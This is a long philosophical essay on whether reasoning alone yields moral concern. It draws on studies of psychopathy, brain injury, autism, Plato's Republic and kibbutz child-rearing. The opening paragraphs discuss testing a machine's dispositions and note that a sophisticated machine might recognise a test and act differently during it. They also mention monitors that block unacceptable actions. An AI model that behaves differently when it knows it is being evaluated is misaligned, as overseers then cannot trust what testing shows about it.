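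Howells-Whitaker and Lazar call a disposition "robust" if it would hold across a wide range of circumstances, including inconvenient ones. Kant's shopkeeper treats children fairly only while it is good for business. A machine is much less like him if it phones for an ambulance whether or not anyone is watching, even when it is in a hurry or the sick man can never repay it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that we could test a machine in many more situations than we could test a person, and perhaps examine its inner workings to see what leads it to act. They acknowledge that a sophisticated machine might recognise a test and behave differently during it.

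Moral concern does not require warmth, so a machine like this could have it, but whether it did would depend on how the disposition worked. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar mention several mechanisms that could keep a machine to its principles, including training, written principles, and a monitor that blocks unacceptable actions. A monitor does not seem to give the machine moral concern, just as a guard who stops a thief at every door does not make the thief honest. To have moral concern, the machine would need to count the man's pain as a reason when it decides what to do, and to look for ways to help him that nobody had told it about.

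Many people will feel that something is still missing, because a machine that feels nothing when the man groans does not seem to care whether he recovers. The man might mind this less than the hospital patient in Michael Stocker's example, who learns that his friend visited out of duty. The man needs someone to call an ambulance, stay until it arrives, and notice if he gets worse. A machine that reliably did this for his sake would be a better companion than a passer-by who wept for him and then left.

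This is a serious challenge to the view that concern needs feeling throughout. It does not support the view that intelligence guarantees concern, because Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think people would have to deliberately build the capacities they describe into future models. The reasoner at the station could have had such a disposition from the start if its makers had wanted it to stop for strangers.

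## People who reason well but lack some of the usual feelings

Some people do well on intelligence tests but barely respond to other people's pain, or have trouble working out what others think and feel. Among them, researchers have most closely studied people with psychopathic traits, people with damage to the lower front of the brain, and autistic people.

If reasoning is enough to produce moral concern, someone who reasons well should care about others even while feeling little for them. If concern needs feeling throughout, it should fade whenever the feeling does. If concern needs feeling only at the start, an adult who lost the feeling could go on caring, but a child who never had it would not begin to care.

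Real cases do not test these predictions cleanly. Kant called a person without moral feeling morally dead, so an intelligent person who cared about nobody would not have surprised him. Such a person is much stronger evidence against the claim that intelligence guarantees concern for others than against Kant's view. Most experiments also ask people which acts are wrong, and someone who would walk past a person in need could answer every question correctly.

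### Whether psychopathic offenders know what is wrong

Psychopathy is a cluster of personality traits that includes callousness, lack of remorse, grandiosity, lying and impulsiveness. Prison researchers usually measure it with a checklist by the psychologist Robert Hare. *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems* (Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues, 2019) stresses that people have these traits to different degrees, with no sharp line between psychopaths and everyone else.

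Psychopaths interest philosophers because they look like real amoralists. But an amoralist has to understand moral claims, and in 1995 the psychologist James Blair published evidence that psychopaths do not fully understand them. *Psychopaths and blame* (Levy, 2014) explains the test he used, which psychologists had designed for children. Children as young as three say that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that hitting someone or pulling hair is wrong whatever the teacher says. They treat talking in class as a conventional wrong, which depends on somebody's authority, and hitting as a moral wrong, which doesn't.

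Some social animals stop attacking when their opponent shows submission, and Blair suggested that humans have a similar mechanism that makes them hold back when they see distress. In his theory, a child with this mechanism finds another child's tears unpleasant and comes to see hurting people as wrong in itself. A person without it should see no difference between hitting someone and talking in class. The psychopathic offenders in Blair's small sample did fail to separate the two, but surprisingly, they tended to say that every act they were asked about was wrong, no matter who allowed it.

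Perhaps they could not see what is special about hurting someone, or perhaps they called everything wrong because it was an easy way to seem reformed. Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, gave 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy a forced-choice version of the test, which left less room for this strategy. A prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he did, but his IQ and some individual traits did. The researchers concluded that there was not yet enough evidence to say that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong.

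This is the stronger study, since it was larger and its test was harder to fake. But an offender could pass the test by knowing which acts other people consider morally wrong, which would also explain why IQ helped. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an online study in America that asked some people whether *they* found an act acceptable and others whether *society* would. If people high in psychopathy merely misjudged what society thinks, psychopathy should have had the same relation to both sets of answers. The results suggested that they differed from other people partly in their own standards and partly in their grasp of society's.

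### How far their moral judgements differ

*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) pooled 23 studies, with 27 samples and 4,376 participants. It left out Blair's kind of test and included two others. The first was sacrificial dilemmas, in which people decide whether to harm one person to save several, for example by pushing a heavy man off a footbridge to stop a runaway train. The second came from the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who studied the reasons people give for moral decisions, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his dying wife. Kohlberg ranked appeals to human rights highest, then appeals to law and convention, then appeals to self-interest.

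The overall correlation between psychopathy and atypical moral judgement was 0.14, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Psychopathy therefore accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in people's answers. The true correlation may be even lower, because it was 0.18 in published studies and only 0.03 in unpublished ones. These results are evidence against the view that psychopaths are very bad at moral reasoning.

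Part of the correlation between psychopathy and atypical moral judgment may not reflect a moral fault. Marshall and colleagues counted willingness to sacrifice one person for several as atypical, but a utilitarian such as Singer might give the same answer out of concern for the larger number. The Kohlberg tests are easier to interpret. Across five samples, people higher in psychopathy appealed less often to principles such as human rights, with a correlation of −0.22. *Rational, emotional, or both?* found that the four parts of Hare's psychopathy checklist had contrasting relations to people's answers. Some of these could cancel out in the total score, which may therefore hide larger differences.

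A separate analysis of nine samples, with 4,294 people, comes closest to measuring concern. Participants said which considerations mattered to them when they judged right and wrong. Those higher in psychopathy tended to give less weight to whether someone got hurt, with a correlation of −0.26. But they also gave less weight to fairness, purity and respect for authority, and Marshall and colleagues could not show that the difference for harm was reliably larger. People with these traits may find most moral considerations rather unimportant.

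A person high in psychopathy may know what is right and have little interest in doing it. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues, 2013) reports that among 102 French university students, psychopathic traits were related to what the students said they would do in a dilemma, but not to what they judged acceptable.

In *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, Cardinale and Marsh (2015) found that psychopathy affected people's judgements about frightening others but hardly affected their judgements about injuring them. They argue that standard dilemmas test abstract principles, which a person can apply without any feeling for the victim. People can learn as a rule that stabbing someone is wrong, but recognising that a quiet threat is wrong may depend more on caring that the other person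 is afraid.

An internalist can still say that the students who would do what they judged unacceptable were not sincere, or were using moral words in the "inverted commas" sense described by the philosopher R. M. Hare (not the Hare who wrote the checklist). None of these tests can settle that, because they record only people's answers. But psychopathy is good evidence that a person can reason competently about morality while caring much less about others than most people do.

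### Psychopathy and intelligence

The American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley gave one of the first detailed clinical descriptions of psychopathy in *The Mask of Sanity* (1941). *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample* quotes his description of the psychopath as "usually more clever than the average person". Fiction has often used this idea, most famously with the cannibal psychiatrist Hannibal Lecter. If Cleckley were right, intelligence would seem to go with a lack of moral concern.

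Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues combined 94 studies covering 46,784 participants and found almost no relation between IQ and psychopathy as a whole, though the relation to IQ varied across the parts of psychopathy.

| Part of psychopathy | Typical traits | Correlation with IQ |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | All of those below | −0.07 |
| Interpersonal | Superficial charm, grandiosity | +0.14 |
| Affective | Callousness, shallow feelings | −0.16 |
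| Lifestyle | Impulsiveness, irresponsibility | −0.05 (not statistically significant) |
| Antisocial | Delinquency in youth, many kinds of crime | −0.12 (not statistically significant) |

The typical psychopath is therefore not unusually intelligent. The more intelligent people in these studies were slightly more charming and slightly less callous. The lower callousness gives some support to the claim that intelligence *tends* to produce concern, but intelligence accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation in callousness, and a third factor, such as a rough childhood, could both lower IQ and make people callous.

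The weak correlation is much stronger evidence against the claim that intelligence *guarantees* concern, because it means that many highly intelligent people must also be highly callous. To keep the claim, a rationalist has to find a mistake in these people's reasoning other than the callousness itself.

### Whether psychopaths also reason badly about their own lives

The philosophers Jeanette Kennett and Heidi Maibom think psychopaths do not reason well even about what they want for themselves. A psychopath may talk his way into a good job, get bored after a month, and steal a laptop that anyone could trace to him. He wanted the salary and had an easy way to keep it. In Kant's terms, he willed the end but not the means. On this view, someone who fails to act on his own reasons unsurprisingly fails to act on moral ones too, so his behavior does not show what a really good reasoner would do.

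Hare's checklist seems to support this, since it includes impulsiveness and a lack of long-term goals. But that means people score high partly because they are impulsive. To test the reply, we need to know whether callousness itself goes with poor judgement about one's own interests.

*Psychopathy and Decision-Making* reports a study of about 60 offenders who bet on throws of a die. They could choose safe bets, which usually won a little, or risky ones, which usually lost a lot. Offenders who scored high on the antisocial part of a psychopathy questionnaire tended to bet worse (a correlation of −0.35). Callous offenders did not bet worse, and the correlation of +0.18 between callousness and better betting is too small in a group of this size to distinguish from zero.

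This counts against Kennett and Maibom's reply, because it suggests that recklessness and callousness are separate problems that often occur in the same people. But it is far from decisive, since a callous person might bet sensibly for a few minutes and still fail to stick to a plan for ten years.

Jones, Happé and colleagues (2010) provide some evidence on the other side in *Feeling, caring, knowing*, which compared 96 boys aged 9 to 16. Some had serious conduct problems and callous traits, some had conduct problems without those traits, some were autistic, and the rest were a comparison group. The callous boys were about as good as the comparison boys at working out what other people think. But when they imagined hurting another boy to get something from him, they said they would care less about making him feel bad and more about being the boss. The boys with conduct problems alone did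 not differ from the comparison group, so conduct problems alone do not explain the callous boys' lower concern.

The callous boys also cared less about being punished when they imagined lashing out at someone who had provoked them. A rationalist could see a failure of reasoning here, since Nagel argued that ignoring another person's pain is like ignoring one's own future pain, and these boys seemed inclined to ignore both. But they also reported feeling less fear than the comparison boys. A Humean will say that a boy who feels little fear and little sympathy has little reason to dread punishment or spare his victim, and that his reasoning may be perfectly good.

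Even if actual psychopaths are poor planners, a rationalist would still have to show that better planning would make them care about others. It might only make them more successful. Jones and colleagues similarly worry that treatment which teaches callous boys to recognise emotions could make them better manipulators. The callous boys' skill at reading other people also counts against Railton's suggestion that ethical sensitivity and general intelligence have a common source, at least for the part of intelligence involved in reading people.

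### Losing feeling as an adult

Brain injuries in adults are a better test than psychopathy of whether someone who already cares about people needs feeling to keep caring, because psychopathic traits usually appear early. The important region is the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain, which helps connect what we think about with what we feel.

The neurologist Antonio Damasio described the best-known patient of this kind in *Descartes' Error* (1994). Elliot, as Damasio called him, was in his thirties and doing well in business when surgeons removed a tumour from this part of his brain. His intelligence remained high. He could think of many ways to handle a social problem and foresee where each would lead, and he did well on a test of moral reasoning. But he could no longer keep to a schedule or judge whom to trust. He lost his job, his savings and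 his marriage. He told Damasio that subjects which had once stirred strong feelings in him no longer moved him.

Elliot had not become cruel, and Damasio found him pleasant company. But we can't tell from his case whether reason alone can sustain moral concern, because his practical reasoning was impaired along with his feelings. He could list his options and still not know what to do. Damasio concluded that we need feeling to make sensible decisions of any kind, including selfish ones. If he is right, rationalists can no longer use a person without feelings as an example of someone who thinks clearly about what to do.

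Michael Koenigs and colleagues (2007) gave moral dilemmas to six patients with damage to this region on both sides of the brain. The patients were much more willing than other people to say that one should push the man off the footbridge, but their judgements were otherwise mostly ordinary. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of such studies, patients like these typically answer as others do about matters like tax fraud, and differ only when the dilemma involves seriously injuring someone with their own hands. They also tend to judge acts by their results and pay too little attention to intentions, so they may judge a poisoner too leniently if the victim survives.

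A difference in feeling probably explains why the patients judge the footbridge dilemma differently. Most people's palms sweat slightly when they consider a dilemma like this, and those who sweat more are less likely to approve of the killing. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* notes that the patients do not have this reaction before they approve of the killing. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) studied patients with damage to the hippocampus, a structure deeper in the brain that is important for memory. Those patients had stronger bodily reactions than other people and more often refused to harm one person to save several.

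The answers Koenigs's patients gave don't show that they had stopped caring about people. Someone who cared about nobody would have no reason to save the five on the track. The patients may still have cared about the five and lost only the horror of killing with their own hands. Or they may have been applying a rule such as "save the most lives" without caring about anyone. Guy Kahane and colleagues warn against treating such answers as evidence of impartial concern for the greater good, and these patients were only saying what someone ought to do.

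These patients still had emotions. *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that they also played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. The patients rejected unfair offers more often than other people did, although this cost them money, and they seem to have felt plenty of anger on their own behalf. *The neurobiology of moral sense*, another review, says that patients with damage to this region show little empathy towards victims and are indifferent when someone breaks a moral rule. The evidence as a whole suggests that these adults keep most of what they know about right and wrong, while their concern for others weakens but doesn't disappear.

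### Never having had the feeling

In 1999, Steven Anderson, Damasio and others reported on two adults, aged 20 and 23, who had suffered damage to the same part of the brain as infants. Both had normal basic mental abilities and had grown up in stable homes with attentive parents. According to *The role of medial prefrontal cortex in early social cognition*, the two shared several problems with people injured as adults. They took little notice of the future consequences of their actions, and attempts to change their behaviour failed.

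But they were much worse in other ways. They stole and were violent towards people and property. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* adds that they lacked empathy. Elliot could still reason well about moral problems, whereas these two approached moral dilemmas mainly from their own point of view and thought about how to avoid punishment. Their condition closely resembled psychopathy.

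The age at injury matters because an adult patient has already had decades of ordinary feeling. He has felt sorry for a crying brother and ashamed of hitting him, and has learned from this what hurting people means. If he then loses much of the feeling, he can still use what he learned. An infant with the same injury never has these experiences. Anderson and his colleagues found roughly what we should expect if concern needs feeling to begin but can partly continue without it. If feeling only accompanied moral thought, the age at which a person lost it should make little difference.

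Brain damage early in life usually does less harm than the same damage later, because a young brain can reorganise itself. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* offers two explanations of why the ventromedial prefrontal cortex seems different. Other parts of the brain may need this region in order to develop normally, or it may help us learn which feelings belong to which situations, so a person injured later can still rely on associations formed while the region was working. The second explanation is close to what Darwin and Midgley would have expected.

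Two patients are very few, but others have had similar problems. *Prefrontal damage in childhood and changes in the development of personality* describes a man whose childhood head injury left him impulsive and socially disinhibited, although his memory and thinking were good. It also mentions a case from 1948 that doctors called a "primary social defect". The problems sometimes become obvious only years after the injury, when people expect more of the child.

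A rationalist can reply that these people lacked more than sympathy. They did not learn from punishment or think ahead, so they may have had trouble learning from experience of any kind, and their moral reasoning was poor. This is a fair objection to treating them as good reasoners without feeling. But they had normal intelligence and parents who tried to teach them, and they still did not work out for themselves that other people's interests matter, so ordinary intelligence did not make up for whatever they were missing.

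### Kennett and McGeer on autism and conscience

Autistic people often find it hard to tell what others are thinking, and for a long time many researchers thought they lacked empathy altogether. *Patterns of Contagious Yawning and Itching Differ Amongst Adults With Autistic Traits* notes that the psychiatrist Christopher Gillberg proposed "disorders of empathy" as a name for all forms of autism. Some philosophers concluded from this supposed lack of empathy that autistic people are not full moral agents, because they believed moral agency requires empathy. Critical Neurodiversity's *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020) describes and disputes this argument.

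In *Autism, empathy and moral agency*, Kennett (2002) reversed this argument. Many autistic people plainly have a conscience. Temple Grandin, an autistic scientist who designs humane equipment for handling livestock, has described how she worked out social rules by observation and sorted them into groups, separating serious wrongs, such as injuring people, from matters of courtesy. She had to work out consciously what most people pick up without thinking, and she put a lot of effort into it.

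Kennett's argument can be set out in steps:

1. Psychopaths and autistic people both lack empathy.
2. Psychopaths are amoral, but many autistic people are conscientious.
3. So a lack of empathy cannot be what makes psychopaths amoral.
4. Conscientious autistic people want to do what there is good reason to do, and they look for that reason by thinking.
5. So the essential moral motive is respect for reasons, as Kant thought, and not sympathy, as Hume thought.

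If this is right, autistic people are living examples of Kant's cold philanthropist, and rationalists have the evidence they need.

In *Varieties of moral agency*, McGeer (2008) accepts that many autistic people are conscientious but denies that reason alone makes them so. She thinks moral concern has several emotional sources, including compassion, which grows out of attachment to particular people, and concern about one's place in a group. Another is a desire for order and meaning in the world as a whole, which she thinks is especially strong in many autistic people. They may be passionately upset when someone breaks a rule, so their desire for order still involves feeling. On this view, moral concern requires some feeling, as Hume thought, but he was wrong about which feelings matter.

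McGeer shows that Kennett concludes too quickly that if moral concern doesn't come from sympathy, it must come from reason. It is less clear that a desire for order amounts to moral concern. One young autistic man wanted a constitutional amendment requiring every household to own a well-tuned piano, a strong view about how the world should be that had little to do with anyone's welfare. A person moved only by a desire for order might find an untuned piano as upsetting as an injured child. Grandin's categories suggest that she does not, and that she cares about what happens to people apart from her desire for order.

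### What research now suggests about autism and empathy

Kennett's argument depends on the premise that autistic people and psychopaths both lack empathy. This premise is the argument's weakest point, because it is plausible only if we ignore the difference between cognitive and affective empathy.

Jones and colleagues tested the same boys on how well they understood other people's thoughts and how much they cared about other people's feelings. In one task, a boy secretly moves some chocolate while a girl is out of sight, but she sees him through a window. Participants had to say where the boy thinks she will look for it. In another, they watched animated triangles trick each other and described what was happening. The autistic boys scored lower than the comparison boys on both tasks. But when they imagined hurting someone, they cared as much about the victim's feelings as the comparison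 boys did, and they said they would feel worse about their own behaviour than the callous boys did.

The stories about hurting someone told the boys how the victim felt, so they did not have to work it out. This was a sensible way to separate the two kinds of empathy. It also suggests that an autistic boy who ignores a friend's distress may not have noticed it. The study is limited because nearly everyone got close to full marks on the chocolate task, the autistic and callous groups had only 21 boys each, and boys who say they would care may not behave that way.

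Later reviews support the same broad picture, with some qualifications. *The relationship between psychopathy and autism* (2024) describes the proposal that autistic people have difficulty with cognitive but not affective empathy, while people with psychopathy have the opposite difficulty. *Differential roles of alexithymia components in linking autistic traits to personal distress* (2026) reports that researchers consistently find lower cognitive empathy in autistic people but disagree about affective empathy, with some finding less than usual and others finding as much or more.

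One reason for the disagreement is that researchers often fail to separate personal distress from sympathetic concern. Someone overwhelmed by another person's crying may leave the room, which can look like indifference even though it is nearly the opposite. People also vary in how well they identify their own feelings, which affects how they answer questionnaires about them. The evidence shows that nobody should assume an autistic person lacks ordinary affective empathy, though it doesn't show that every autistic person has it.

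So the evidence from autistic people supports Kant's side much less than Kennett hoped. Their conscience may rest on sympathy, just as other people's often does, and *Moral Agency, Rules, and Temporality* (2022) defends a sentimentalist account of autistic moral agency. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Autism and Sociopathy* gives two other ways to explain the contrast with psychopaths. The first is that both groups understand morality equally well but only autistic people have internalised Kantian rules. The second is that both groups have the same empathy but only autistic people grasp the difference between moral and conventional wrongs. Two sets of results weaken the second explanation. Those from Jones and colleagues count against the claim that the groups have the same empathy, and those from Aharoni and colleagues make it doubtful that psychopaths cannot grasp the difference.

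An important part of Kennett's argument still holds. A person can have great difficulty reading others and still care about them, and explicit reasoning can do much of what quick social intuition does for most people, and may do some of it better. Jefferson and Sifferd (2023), in *Responsible Agency and the Importance of Moral Audience*, argue that autistic people often depend less on the approval of those around them in making moral judgements. Applying a rule consistently can protect them when the people around them bend it. The conscience that Darwin described takes much of its content from the community, and his account of the man who had to avenge his wife's death shows how much harm this can cause. A person who asks whether the rule really permits the killing is less dangerous to others.

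*Compassionate and Cognitively Diverse* takes a more modest Kantian position than Kennett's. It argues that compassionate feelings are a normal part of Kantian virtue but not strictly necessary for it, so Kant's account can include people with unusual feelings whom Aristotle's would leave out. This is an attractive view of how to judge people, but it does not address whether anyone without such feelings would come to care about others.

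### The feelings these people still have

Nobody in these studies is like the reasoner at the station, who has never had any affection or sympathy. People with psychopathic traits want money, excitement and status, and many lose their tempers easily. Elliot had already lived more than thirty years with ordinary feelings. Many autistic people feel a great deal, sometimes more than they can easily bear.

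The cases show that understanding people and caring about them can occur separately. Callous boys can follow another person's thoughts and not mind hurting him, while autistic boys may have trouble following those thoughts but mind very much if they hurt him. Making the reasoner even better at working out what the man on the steps is going through would therefore probably not make it stop for him.

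These cases are much weaker evidence that feeling can be separated from practical reasoning, because people who lose much of one tend to lose some of the other. Elliot could not run his own life, and neither could the two people injured as infants. Human beings may need the same brain systems for both. That would explain why we find no one who plans superbly and feels nothing, but it would not show that such a mind is impossible, since another kind of mind might plan differently.

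These cases also do not isolate sympathy from the other feelings that might lead to concern. The callous boys felt less fear as well as less sympathy for their victims, and we cannot tell how much each contributed. A child who is never frightened may have trouble understanding why frightening someone is cruel. It would help to find people who had ordinary fear, pride and foresight but had never been moved by anyone else's suffering, and to see whether they helped strangers when nobody would find out. Even they would probably have had parents who fed them, comforted them and told them not to hit other children, so any concern they showed might have come from their upbringing rather than their own reasoning.

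## Plato's plan for raising children in common, and children raised without parents

In Book V of the *Republic* (translated by Paul Shorey in *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1930), Plato has Socrates argue that the people in charge of an ideal city would care more about one another if none of them knew which children were theirs. If children learn to care about other people from the adults who love them, we would expect the opposite, that a child with no parents of its own would care less.

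### How Plato would hide children from their parents

The plan covers only the guardians, who rule and defend the city. Guardian men and women live and eat together and own no private property. The rulers pair them off at festivals by drawing lots, and secretly rig the draw so that the best men and women have the most children.

Officials take the newborns to a nursery in a separate quarter of the city. Mothers go there to breastfeed when they have milk, but the officials do everything they can to stop a woman from recognising her own baby. Nurses handle the sleepless nights, and Socrates's companion Glaucon says this makes motherhood an easy job. The officials secretly get rid of babies who have defects or inferior parents, which may mean leaving them to die.

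The guardians still use words such as "father" and "sister", but dates determine whom they call by these names. A man calls every child born in the seventh or tenth month after he became a bridegroom his son or daughter, and these children all call him father. Children born while the same group of parents was having babies call one another brother and sister.

Socrates thinks that division is the worst thing for a city and unity the best. A city is united when its people are glad and sorry about the same things. In an ordinary city, one household may mourn a son while the neighbours celebrate a birth, because each says "mine" about different people. Socrates compares a well-run city to a body, where the whole person feels the pain of a hurt finger, and we say that the *person* has a pain in his finger. He thinks the guardians would feel one another's troubles in this way if they all said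 "mine" about the same people.

Plato also expects practical benefits. The guardians would have no lawsuits over property or family, since they would own nothing but their bodies. A young man would not hit an older one, partly because the older man might be his father, and partly because bystanders would rush to help the victim as his sons, brothers or fathers.

Plato wants to extend family feeling, so that each guardian feels like a parent towards a whole generation. Swift's Houyhnhnms, by contrast, have no fondness for their foals. McAleer (2020), in *Plato's Republic*, describes the proposal as the "abolition or de-privatization" of the traditional family, and "de-privatization" fits it better. Socrates insists that the guardians must give the people they call parents the care and obedience that real parents receive. He also relies on parental love in war. The guardians will take their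 children to watch battles, and he says that every creature fights better in front of its young.

Plato therefore wants the guardians' partiality to cover everyone in their class, rather than asking them to reason their way to impartiality. Hierocles later had a similar idea when he told people to call their cousins "brothers", but he drew others in towards the family, while Plato removes the family from the centre and hopes that the feeling will spread to everybody else.

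### Aristotle's objections

Aristotle, Plato's student, thinks the plan would leave the guardians caring less about everyone. In Book II of the *Politics*, he points out that "all the guardians say 'mine'" can mean two things. Each guardian might say it separately, as a mother says it of her only child, or they might say it jointly, as the residents of a block of flats might say the stairs are theirs. He thinks people who share a thousand sons could say it only in the joint sense, and that this does nothing to create harmony.

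Aristotle adds that whatever the largest number of people share gets the "least care", because everyone expects someone else to look after it, just as a household with many servants often gets worse service than one with few. A guardian with a thousand sons would have only a tiny share in each, and would not know whether any child of his had survived. Aristotle thought it much better to be somebody's real cousin than a son of this kind.

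Aristotle's best-known objection is that love in Plato's city would be "watery", like a little sweet wine in a great deal of water. He thinks people care most about something when it is their own and when it is the only one they have. No guardian could think of any child in either way.

Aristotle also doubts that the guardians would hesitate to hit their elders. People hold back from striking a father because they know who he is. Plato thinks that a young man who doesn't know who his father is will be careful with every older man, while Aristotle thinks he will be careful with none. Aristotle is probably right if there are hundreds of possible fathers, since a one in five hundred chance of hitting one's own is a weak deterrent. He also expects people to find out who their parents are, because children look like their parents. He had read that a people in Libya who shared their wives used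 this resemblance to identify each child's father.

Plato has a fair answer to the point about neglect, because he gives the babies to nurses whose job is to look after them. The comparison with wine is also questionable, since it assumes that each person has a fixed amount of affection. Parents who have a second child do not usually love the first one half as much. But Aristotle's objection doesn't need that assumption. Affection may have to begin with a few particular people, and someone who never loved anyone in particular would then have no affection to extend to others. Darwin similarly suggested that the social instincts grew out of the affection between parents and young.

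Plato and Aristotle therefore disagree about something we can test. If Plato is right, loosening the tie between particular parents and children should make people care more about the rest of their community. Aristotle's view implies that they would care less, because he thought wide concern grows out of close bonds.

### Communal child-rearing on the kibbutz

Aristotle wrote that watching somebody build a city like Plato's would throw "great light" on the question. The Israeli kibbutz is probably the closest anyone has come to building one. Aviezer, van IJzendoorn and colleagues (1994), in *"Children of the Dream" Revisited*, describe kibbutzim as cooperative, democratic communities of about 400 to 900 people, which young socialists and Zionists began to found in the early twentieth century. The founders wanted to end fathers' absolute authority over their families, free women to work on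 equal terms with men, and discourage individualism. They also wanted to keep the children alive, so in the early days the children lived in the only brick building and never went hungry, while the adults slept in tents and rationed their own food.

Kibbutz children lived from infancy in a children's house with others their own age. A caregiver, called a *metapelet*, taught them table manners, sharing and other habits. Before the 1940s, two or three caregivers looked after 12 to 18 children, and parents could visit only at set times. Kibbutzim later relaxed these rules, partly under the influence of John Bowlby, the British psychiatrist who developed attachment theory. Groups shrank to four to seven children, and from the early 1960s mothers visited during the day for what people jokingly called the "love hour".

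Children on the kibbutz spent the afternoon and evening with their parents, who then put them to bed in the children's house. Two night watchwomen, who changed each week, looked after all the children under 12, making rounds and listening over intercoms. Many societies share child care, but a survey of 183 found none in which infants regularly slept away from their parents.

Unlike parents in Plato's city, kibbutz parents knew which children were theirs, and the founders hoped to preserve parents' love while relieving them of much of the work. The system covered everyone, not just a ruling class, and no official arranged who had children with whom. The kibbutz can therefore show the effects of loosening the bond between parents and children, but not of concealing whose child is whose.

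Some observations support Plato's belief that family feeling can develop between people who are not related. Faigin found in 1958 that two-year-olds already had a strong sense of belonging to their group, talked about "we" and "ours", and defended one another against children from other groups. Children who grew up together rarely married one another, apparently because they felt like brothers and sisters. But these children had shared bedrooms and meals for years, whereas Plato expected that calling children his own would make a guardian feel like their father, even though he hardly knew them.

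Aristotle's prediction about neglect was wrong for most of the day. Researchers rated kibbutz child care as the best in Israel, with small groups and one adult for every three or four children. Kibbutz fathers also spent more time with their infants than city fathers did. A shared responsibility need not be neglected if the community assigns it to particular people. At night, however, different women took turns looking after all the children, which was the kind of care Aristotle had warned about.

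### Sleeping at home or in the children's house

By the 1980s, many but not all kibbutzim had moved children's beds into the family home. This allowed *Sleeping Out of Home in a Kibbutz Communal Arrangement* (Sagi, van IJzendoorn and colleagues, 1994) to compare 25 infants who slept at home with 23 who slept in communal houses. All were 14 to 22 months old and spent their days in similar infants' houses.

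The researchers used a standard test called the Strange Situation, in which the mother twice leaves her infant for three minutes and then comes back. A securely attached infant may be upset when she leaves but calms down when she returns. An ambivalent infant wants to be held but also resists her, and may not settle. An avoidant infant ignores her or turns away, but no infant in this study did so. Some researchers add a fourth group, disorganised infants, who seem to have no consistent way of dealing with the separation.

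| Classification | Slept at home (25) | Slept communally (23) |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the disorganised group** | | |
| Secure | 80% | 48% |
| Ambivalent | 20% | 52% |
| **With the disorganised group** | | |
| Secure | 60% | 26% |
| Ambivalent | 8% | 30% |
| Disorganised | 32% | 44% |

Either way, the infants who slept at home were much more likely to be secure. The researchers who classified the infants did not know where each one slept. The two groups were alike in temperament, illnesses, the quality of their daytime care, how they played with their mothers, and how anxious their mothers were about separation. Mothers whose infants slept at home had left them more often and for longer, for example to go on holiday, but further analysis suggested that these absences did not explain the result.

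Sagi and colleagues think the infants could not rely on anyone at night. Infants in the communal houses cried about ten times a week on average, and the woman who came was often someone they hardly knew. A mother who responded quickly all day was absent when her child woke at night. This explanation fits the results well, since psychologists had already linked ambivalent attachment to inconsistent care.

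The study is small, and the infants were not randomly assigned to sleep at home or communally. Parents who cared more about closeness to their children may have pushed for the change sooner. However, all the kibbutzim with communal sleeping voted to end it within two years of the study, and many had waited mainly because they lacked the money to enlarge family homes. A more serious problem is that the study cannot separate the effects of sleeping at home from those of other changes that the move brought. According to Aviezer and colleagues, caregivers had less influence where children slept at home, and both parents and caregivers were more permissive.

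### How the children turned out

An infant who clings to its mother and pushes her away is not failing to care about other people. To decide between Plato and Aristotle, we need to know how kibbutz children treated others as they grew up.

Kibbutz children generally treated other children well. Kibbutz toddlers were more likely than children in city day care to play together in a friendly way. Nursery children from kibbutzim competed less and fought less over toys, although they were also less emotionally involved with their playmates and more verbally aggressive. In 1990 Richman found that kibbutz children were more helpful than other Israeli children, and that the most helpful had parents and caregivers who were born on a kibbutz. This suggests that the children were helpful partly because the adults around them expected it.

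Kibbutz children did less well at emotional closeness. Twenty years after a 1950s study of kibbutz children, researchers interviewed them again and compared them with people from villages where families raised their own children. The two groups had similar education and achievements and got on equally well with their spouses, but there was some evidence that those from kibbutzim found it harder to form intimate friendships. Other studies found that children who slept communally had less need for emotional intimacy. Aviezer and colleagues conclude that kibbutz children became well-functioning adults with less intense feelings towards the people close to them.

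This is roughly what Aristotle meant by watery love, but it doesn't seem to have made anyone less willing to help. Plato could claim it as a success, since he wanted guardians to have no favourites. He would find it harder to explain the results of Oppenheim, Sagi and Lamb, who assessed a group of kibbutz children at the age of five. A secure attachment to their caregiver in infancy was the best predictor of the children's empathy, while attachment to their parents made no significant difference. A later analysis found that secure attachments to mother, father and caregiver together predicted empathy and several other traits better than attachment to the mother alone, which predicted none of them.

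So a close bond with a particular person seems to have mattered even in a community that set out to share its children, though that person did not have to be a parent. If Plato thought that belonging to the whole group could replace such a bond, he was wrong, and so was Aristotle if he thought that only a blood relative could provide it.

By 1994, only three of the 260 kibbutzim still had communal sleeping, as van IJzendoorn (1994) reported in *Attachment in context*. Members had expressed doubts about it since the 1950s, and mothers led the campaign to end it. Aviezer, Sagi and Van Ijzendoorn (2002), in *Balancing the family and the collective in raising children*, argue that it was bound to end because it went against the attachment needs of most parents and children. This is easier to say in hindsight, and other things had also changed. Kibbutzim had become rich enough to build larger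 homes, younger members were less committed to the founders' ideology, and many women were frustrated with the jobs open to them and devoted themselves more to motherhood. Still, most parents were pleased when communal sleeping ended, including many who had opposed ending it.

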